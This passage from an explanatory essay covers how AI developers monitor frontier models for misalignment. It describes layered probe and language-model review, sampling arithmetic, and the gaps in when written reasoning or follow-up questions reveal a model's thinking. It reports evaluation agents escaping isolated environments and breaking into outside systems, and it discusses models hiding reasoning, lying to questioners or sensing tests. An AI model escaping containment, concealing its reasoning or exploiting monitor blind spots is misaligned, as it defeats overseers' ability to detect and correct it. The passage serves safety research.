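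OpenAI has built a system like this for its most capable models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of review before a human response:

1. Activation probes screen the traffic. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as many problems as possible, even if this causes false alarms.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools.
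3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still testing whether its probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). It therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

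An invented example shows how much computing this could save. Suppose the probes flag 2% of conversations and the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the rest. The reviewer then reads 6.9% of all conversations, about 93% fewer than it would without probes. If the probes completely miss a new kind of misbehaviour, each case has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. Over 100 cases, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Random checks are therefore likely to discover a problem that keeps happening, but unlikely to stop a single dangerous incident.

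OpenAI skips the probes for reinforcement learning runs of frontier models and for internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and sends both straight to the language model reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. The reviewer checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever they summarise their earlier work to free up space. OpenAI also plans to leave no more than 30 minutes between checks. The company is willing to have a language model read all of this traffic, although probes would take far less computing.

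The system's results depend on which activity it monitors as well as how accurate it is. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Diario TI reports that OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations. When OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its current monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes to detect another model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

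Both results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed, but they illustrate why r matters so much in monitoring. OpenAI had monitors before July, but monitors can't prevent an incident in traffic they don't cover, and a lower r makes it easier to cover all of it.

A trained reader could fit into the later stages of such a system. Suppose earlier monitors narrowed the 100 million daily conversations in the invented monitoring case to 1,000 for closer investigation. If the reader described 50 activations from each, it would write 25 million tokens a day, instead of the 50 trillion needed to describe every activation. Investigators would still need to know whether they could trust the descriptions, especially if they had to act within minutes.

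### Reading the model's written reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a developer can read the reasoning instead of the activations. A developer can also ask the model a question afterwards. Both take much less computation than a reader trained to describe activations. A language model can review a 10,000-token transcript by processing it once, while describing 50 of the transcript's activations takes about 25,000 tokens. A follow-up question takes even less computation, because the original model has already processed the transcript and only has to write a short reply.

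These methods often work well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment in which monitors that could read agents' reasoning were much better at catching cheating than those that saw only actions. Written reasoning also covers the whole task, while an autoencoder describes one activation at a time. In the test of introspective oversight described earlier, a capable model that read the transcript did better than an Activation Oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all five tasks they used to evaluate their autoencoders' descriptions.

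For most questions, then, a developer should start with the transcript. Adding a reader is worthwhile only when the transcript leaves out some of the model's thinking. It is hard to know how often this happens, but there are signs that it is becoming more common. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes activation-based monitoring more urgent.

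Written reasoning can also mislead, because a model may reach its answer in one way and explain it in another. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide that reasoning. A developer can reduce this risk by not training against the reasoning, but that doesn't help when a more capable model has less need to write out its reasoning.

Follow-up questions have different weaknesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model asked whether a conversation was a test can reread the whole text and notice clues it missed at the time, so an honest "yes" may not show what it believed when it acted. A deceptive model could also lie. An autoencoder's training rewards it for describing the activation as fully as possible, so the researchers think it might report a suspicion that the original model would deny, but they haven't shown this with a model trying to deceive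 its developer. They also note that a simple probe might detect unspoken test awareness just as well.

Developers could measure what a reader adds by testing it on transcripts where methods that use less computing found nothing. For example, they could take 10,000 transcripts that a language model reviewer had passed and whose follow-up answers raised no concern. Reading 50 activations from each would take about 250 million tokens. Investigators could then check the reader's warnings, and a random sample of transcripts without warnings, by searching the training data or experimenting on the model. Confirming many of the warnings would justify using the reader more widely. If investigators confirmed almost none, the computing would be better used to have the reviewer read more transcripts.
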